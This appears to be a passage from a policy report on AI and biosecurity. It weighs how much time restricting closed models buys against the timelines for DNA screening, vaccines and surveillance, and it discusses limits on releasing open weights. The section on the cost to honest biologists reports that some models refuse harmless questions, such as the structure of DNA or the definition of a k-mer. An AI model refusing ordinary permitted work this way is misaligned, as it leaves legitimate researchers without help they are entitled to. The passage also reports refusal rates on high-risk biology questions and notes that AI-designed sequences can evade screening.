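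GloPID-R (2025), a network of research funders, describes that mission as an international goal to have tests, treatments and vaccines developed, tested and available within 100 days of a new pandemic threat. A hundred days would fit into most of the windows above, but they start with an outbreak, not when a model crosses a threshold. The preparation window would have to cover the work that makes a 100-day response possible, such as prototype vaccines, trial sites and factories. That work is going slowly. IPPS's *100 Days Mission 5th Implementation Report Visual Summary* (2026) finds most candidate products stuck at Phase 1, the first small trials in people, and research funding down for most pathogens. Once a vaccine exists, supplying enough of it also takes time. The COVID-19 rollout was the fastest in history, and low-income countries still waited more than two years for adequate coverage,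 according to IFP.

IFP counts protective equipment among the defences that will take years to develop and deploy, but gives no separate figure for stockpiles. Its estimate is for protecting billions of people, and a government could presumably buy existing masks for its own hospital staff much sooner.

| Defence | Time | Fits into three to ten months? |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter safeguards on a closed model | weeks | yes |
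| One DNA company starting to screen | probably weeks or months | yes, but little use alone |
| US screening policy: phasing in | 11 months | just misses |
| US screening policy: writing and phasing in | 29 months | no |
| Screening by over 80% of DNA companies | target of 2030 | no |
| Reporting an outbreak | two weeks to three months after the first case | only with surveillance already in place |
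| Vaccine for a new pathogen | goal of 100 days, then up to years to distribute | only with preparation already done |
| Protective equipment for whole populations | years | no |

A delay can still help when a defence takes longer to develop than the delay lasts. Suppose a closed model crosses a threshold in January 2027, an open-weight model crosses it in July, and an effective defence arrives in October. Restricting access to the closed model would cut the time people could misuse the capability before the defence was ready from nine months to three.

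### What a delay is worth: an illustrative calculation

The numbers in this calculation are invented, because nobody knows the real ones. Assume that once a dangerous capability is freely available, there is a 1% chance each year that someone uses it to cause a catastrophe. Assume also that restrictions reduce this chance to zero while they last. The risk that a delay avoids is then:

risk avoided = 1 − (1 − yearly risk)^(months of delay / 12)

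For a six-month delay, that is about half a percentage point. The table gives the result, in percentage points, for other assumptions.

| Yearly risk | 3 months | 6 months | 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 1% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 5% | 1.3 | 2.5 | 4.2 |

A restriction lowers the chance of catastrophe by roughly the yearly risk multiplied by the delay in years. Plausible delays differ by a factor of about three, but plausible yearly risks differ by far more, so whether a restriction is worthwhile depends mostly on how dangerous the capability is. If a catastrophe would kill a million people, a six-month delay at a yearly risk of 1% would prevent 5,000 deaths on average, which would justify a good deal of inconvenience. At a yearly risk of 0.1%, the same delay would prevent 500.

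The delay avoids this risk only once per threshold. Once an open-weight model reaches the threshold, the yearly risk is the same as it would have been without the delay. Over 20 years, a 1% yearly risk produces a cumulative risk of 18.2%, and a six-month delay at the start reduces that to 17.8%.

Suppose instead that defenders use the six months to build a defence that permanently lowers the yearly risk from 1% to 0.8%. The 20-year risk then falls to 14.5%, and nearly all of the improvement comes from the defence. How much of that improvement is due to the restriction depends on whether defenders would have done the same work without it.

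In practice, restrictions also let some dangerous requests through, and a strict developer buys little time if a competitor with an equally capable model is lenient. In BioTIER's tests of July 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 95% of 398 high-risk biology questions, while GPT-5.5 refused 52%. Someone who put every question to both models, as well as to Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.20, would have got answers to around 60%. BioTIER counts any substantive answer, even a wrong one, so the test doesn't measure how useful the answers would be to an attacker. If restrictions stopped only half of the misuse, a six-month delay would avoid a quarter of a percentage point.

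The assumption of a constant yearly risk probably makes delay look less valuable than it is. Defences should improve over time, so the months just after a capability first appears are likely to be the most dangerous, and a restriction removes those months of exposure.

### Delay as time to adapt

Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the gap between frontier models and widely available ones an adaptation buffer, a limited time in which we know what bad actors will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Toner proposes this as an alternative to trying to stop dangerous capabilities from ever spreading, which would get harder every year because the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance keeps falling. The paper compares this to a world in which a bomb needed less and less uranium. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants, but they would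 eventually have to watch everyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

On this view, governments should treat the delay as advance notice and use it to work on DNA screening, vaccines, protective equipment and disease detection. Toner sees two ways to lengthen that notice. Developers can keep their newest models private for a while, as they mostly do now. They and others can also get better at forecasting which dangerous capabilities are coming, for instance by running uplift trials. Better forecasting restricts nobody, and a month of earlier warning gives defenders as much time as a month of extra delay.

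AISI relies on the same idea when it argues for preparation time in hacking. A commentary in Lawfare recommends that the US government use the time it has now to hire technical staff, build resilience and standardise its tests of open-source models, so that it doesn't have to improvise again as it did over Mythos. The Trump administration banned access to Mythos worldwide and blocked the public release of OpenAI's latest model, then lifted both restrictions at the end of June 2026.

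The best reply to Toner is how governments have used the buffer so far. Toner thought that the buffer for known pathogens had already begun, citing OpenAI's statement about Deep Research, a product from February 2025, that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Since then, the US government has issued its screening policy 15 months late, and funding for pandemic research has declined. If that is how governments use a buffer, each restriction is worth little more than the half a percentage point in the illustration.

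Toner also concedes that a buffer may be too short, particularly if several new threats arrive at once or if a new technique suddenly makes already released models more dangerous. These are good reasons to start on defences that take a long time to build before a closed model crosses the threshold. The delay is still worth keeping, since defenders who are behind schedule need the extra months most.

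### The cost to honest biologists

The opposing view is that restrictions on closed models mostly inconvenience people with legitimate questions. BioTIER includes 144 harmless questions, some deliberately close to dangerous topics. Most of the 52 models it tested answered more than 98% of these, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 only 78.7%.

The biologists at bede.im report that Claude Opus refused test questions about the structure of DNA and the definition of a k-mer (a short stretch of sequence, basic to genome analysis) in the same week that it freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses. When Claude Opus 5.5 refused their question about clinical samples, open-weight models answered it for between four cents and a dollar each.

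Someone with bad intentions can switch models just as easily. The open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of BioTIER's 398 high-risk questions, and every open-weight model tested refused fewer than half. Once an open-weight model is capable enough to be dangerous, closed models' refusals will stop very few attackers but will still slow researchers down. NTI's horizon scan warns that limiting access may also leave outsiders knowing less about what the restricted models can do, which makes it harder to decide how to govern them.

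How much time access restrictions buy depends largely on how capable a model must be to help an attacker. BioTIER measures only whether a model is willing to help, and a willing model may not be capable enough. As long as every open-weight model is below that capability threshold, a closed model's refusals still deny an attacker help that isn't available elsewhere.

Developers can also make their filters more precise. Between May and July 2026, the share of high-risk questions that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while the share of harmless questions it answered changed by no more than about two percentage points. BioTIER proposes three tiers of access. Models would refuse ordinary users a small set of the most dangerous requests, such as detailed help with evading DNA screening. They would discuss dual-use laboratory methods with verified researchers, and answer everything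 else for everyone. OpenAI has already given GPT-Rosalind, a life sciences model, to vetted partners that include biodefence organisations, according to the newsletter *Five Things (June 5, 2026)*.

The critics' case is strongest once open-weight models have caught up, because the closed model's refusals then lose most of their protective value. Some careless attackers will still use the most convenient service, where a developer might notice them, but that is a better reason for monitoring than for refusing requests. Developers could therefore review their biology filters after each major open-weight release and relax those that no longer protect anything. Without such reviews, the filters will keep hindering researchers indefinitely, even though their benefit ends within months.

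### Controls on DNA and laboratory work

An attacker needs materials and practical skill as well as information, and some researchers think controls should target the materials and skill. Chan and colleagues conclude that AI so far helps mainly with the digital part of the work. In one 2026 study of computer-based tasks, novices with a language model were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, but the large laboratory trial found no significant overall effect.

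IFP and its research partners assessed more than 200 points at which someone could interrupt an attack, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and found none as promising as synthetic DNA. Almost every route to an engineered pandemic pathogen requires it. An order shows what the customer wants and who they are, and gene-length DNA is difficult to make at home. DNA is also now cheap enough to be a concern. The researchers who built poliovirus in 2002 spent $300,000, and the equivalent material now costs less than $1,000.

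Unlike restrictions on models, DNA screening works whichever model an attacker has used, and it continues to work after a developer publishes weights. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed a June 2026 open letter asking for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

IFP argues that screening can deter attackers even if some companies don't take part. It compares screening to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter for tracing stolen cars. Theft fell sharply in American cities that introduced LoJack, although fewer than 2% of cars had one, because thieves couldn't tell which. In IFP's own model, however, screening brings little benefit until more than half of DNA companies do it, so the comparison overstates what low coverage can achieve. But it explains why IFP opposes publishing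 lists of the companies that screen. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known providers have publicly identifiable screening. Others may screen without advertising it, so nobody knows exactly how far the world is from 80%.

The current US rules on synthetic DNA leave large gaps. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*, gives the reactions of two biosecurity researchers. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomes the policy but notes that it covers only federally funded scientists and exempts the shortest sequences. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins says that it doesn't apply abroad or to benchtop machines already in use, and that there are many ways to modify DNA without synthesising it from scratch. Her last point is in tension with IFP's claim that almost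 every route needs synthetic DNA.

*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that the policy may also lead foreign companies to adopt screening, to keep their access to the American market. IFP found at least one case, a German supplier that began using a premium screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US research grants. But about a third of the companies that make gene-length DNA are in China, more than in any other country, and an attacker doesn't need to buy from a supplier whose customers qualify for American grants.

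AI may also weaken the physical barriers. Screening software often looks for similarity to known dangerous sequences, and Chan and colleagues warn that AI can design sequences that have the same function but look different. They also cite an analysis arguing that researchers have overestimated how much the need for practical skill protects us. It found that current frontier models could accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. Novices may still fail at the lab work, as most did in the laboratory trial, but that trial used older models.

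Controls on materials look like the better long-term protection because they still work after open-weight models catch up. But most of these controls will take effect between late 2027 and 2030, and restrictions on models are most useful until then. A government therefore doesn't have to choose between the two.

### Restricting open release

Under all of these positions, open-weight models eventually gain dangerous capabilities. A government that could stop developers from publishing dangerous weights might prevent that. At the 1% yearly risk used above, a six-month delay avoids half a percentage point of risk, while ten years without an open release would avoid about 9.6 points. If it worked, stopping publication would avoid far more risk than any other policy on models.

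Even people who worry about open-weight models often hesitate to go this far. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks of Open Models* raises the possibility of global regulation but doesn't support regulating open models today. It calls for using the remaining time to look for alternatives. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) looks for a middle course between fully open and fully closed release.

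Restrictions on open release would need China's agreement, because the best downloadable model is Chinese. If only the United States banned open releases, models with dangerous biological capabilities would become downloadable just as soon. The Chinese government has so far let developers publish their models, although dangerous models threaten people in China too. The two governments would have to agree on which capabilities are too dangerous to publish and how to test for them before release.

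Toner's objection applies here even if China agrees, because enforcement has to become more intrusive as training gets cheaper. A permanent ban would probably fail for this reason. A temporary ban is more realistic, because only a few companies can train a frontier-level model in the first year or two after a model of that level first appears. Toner notes that many people who call for nonproliferation say, when pressed, that they want a delay of about that length. In the illustration, a two-year delay would avoid two percentage points of risk, four times as much as a six-month delay.

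Governments could also let developers publish weights on the condition that they first remove dangerous material from the training data. *Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good* describes an experiment called Deep Ignorance that tested this kind of filtering on models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models scored close to chance on questions about biological risks and kept their general abilities. Even after the researchers trained them on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of the missing material, they still did much worse than unfiltered models. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

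Filtering training data doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that a user pastes in or that the model finds through a search. It is also unproven at scale. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in the experiment, and OpenAI's partial filtering of gpt-oss made little difference to its biology scores. But a Chinese developer could filter its data and still publish its weights, so Beijing would give up much less by agreeing to filtering than to a ban.
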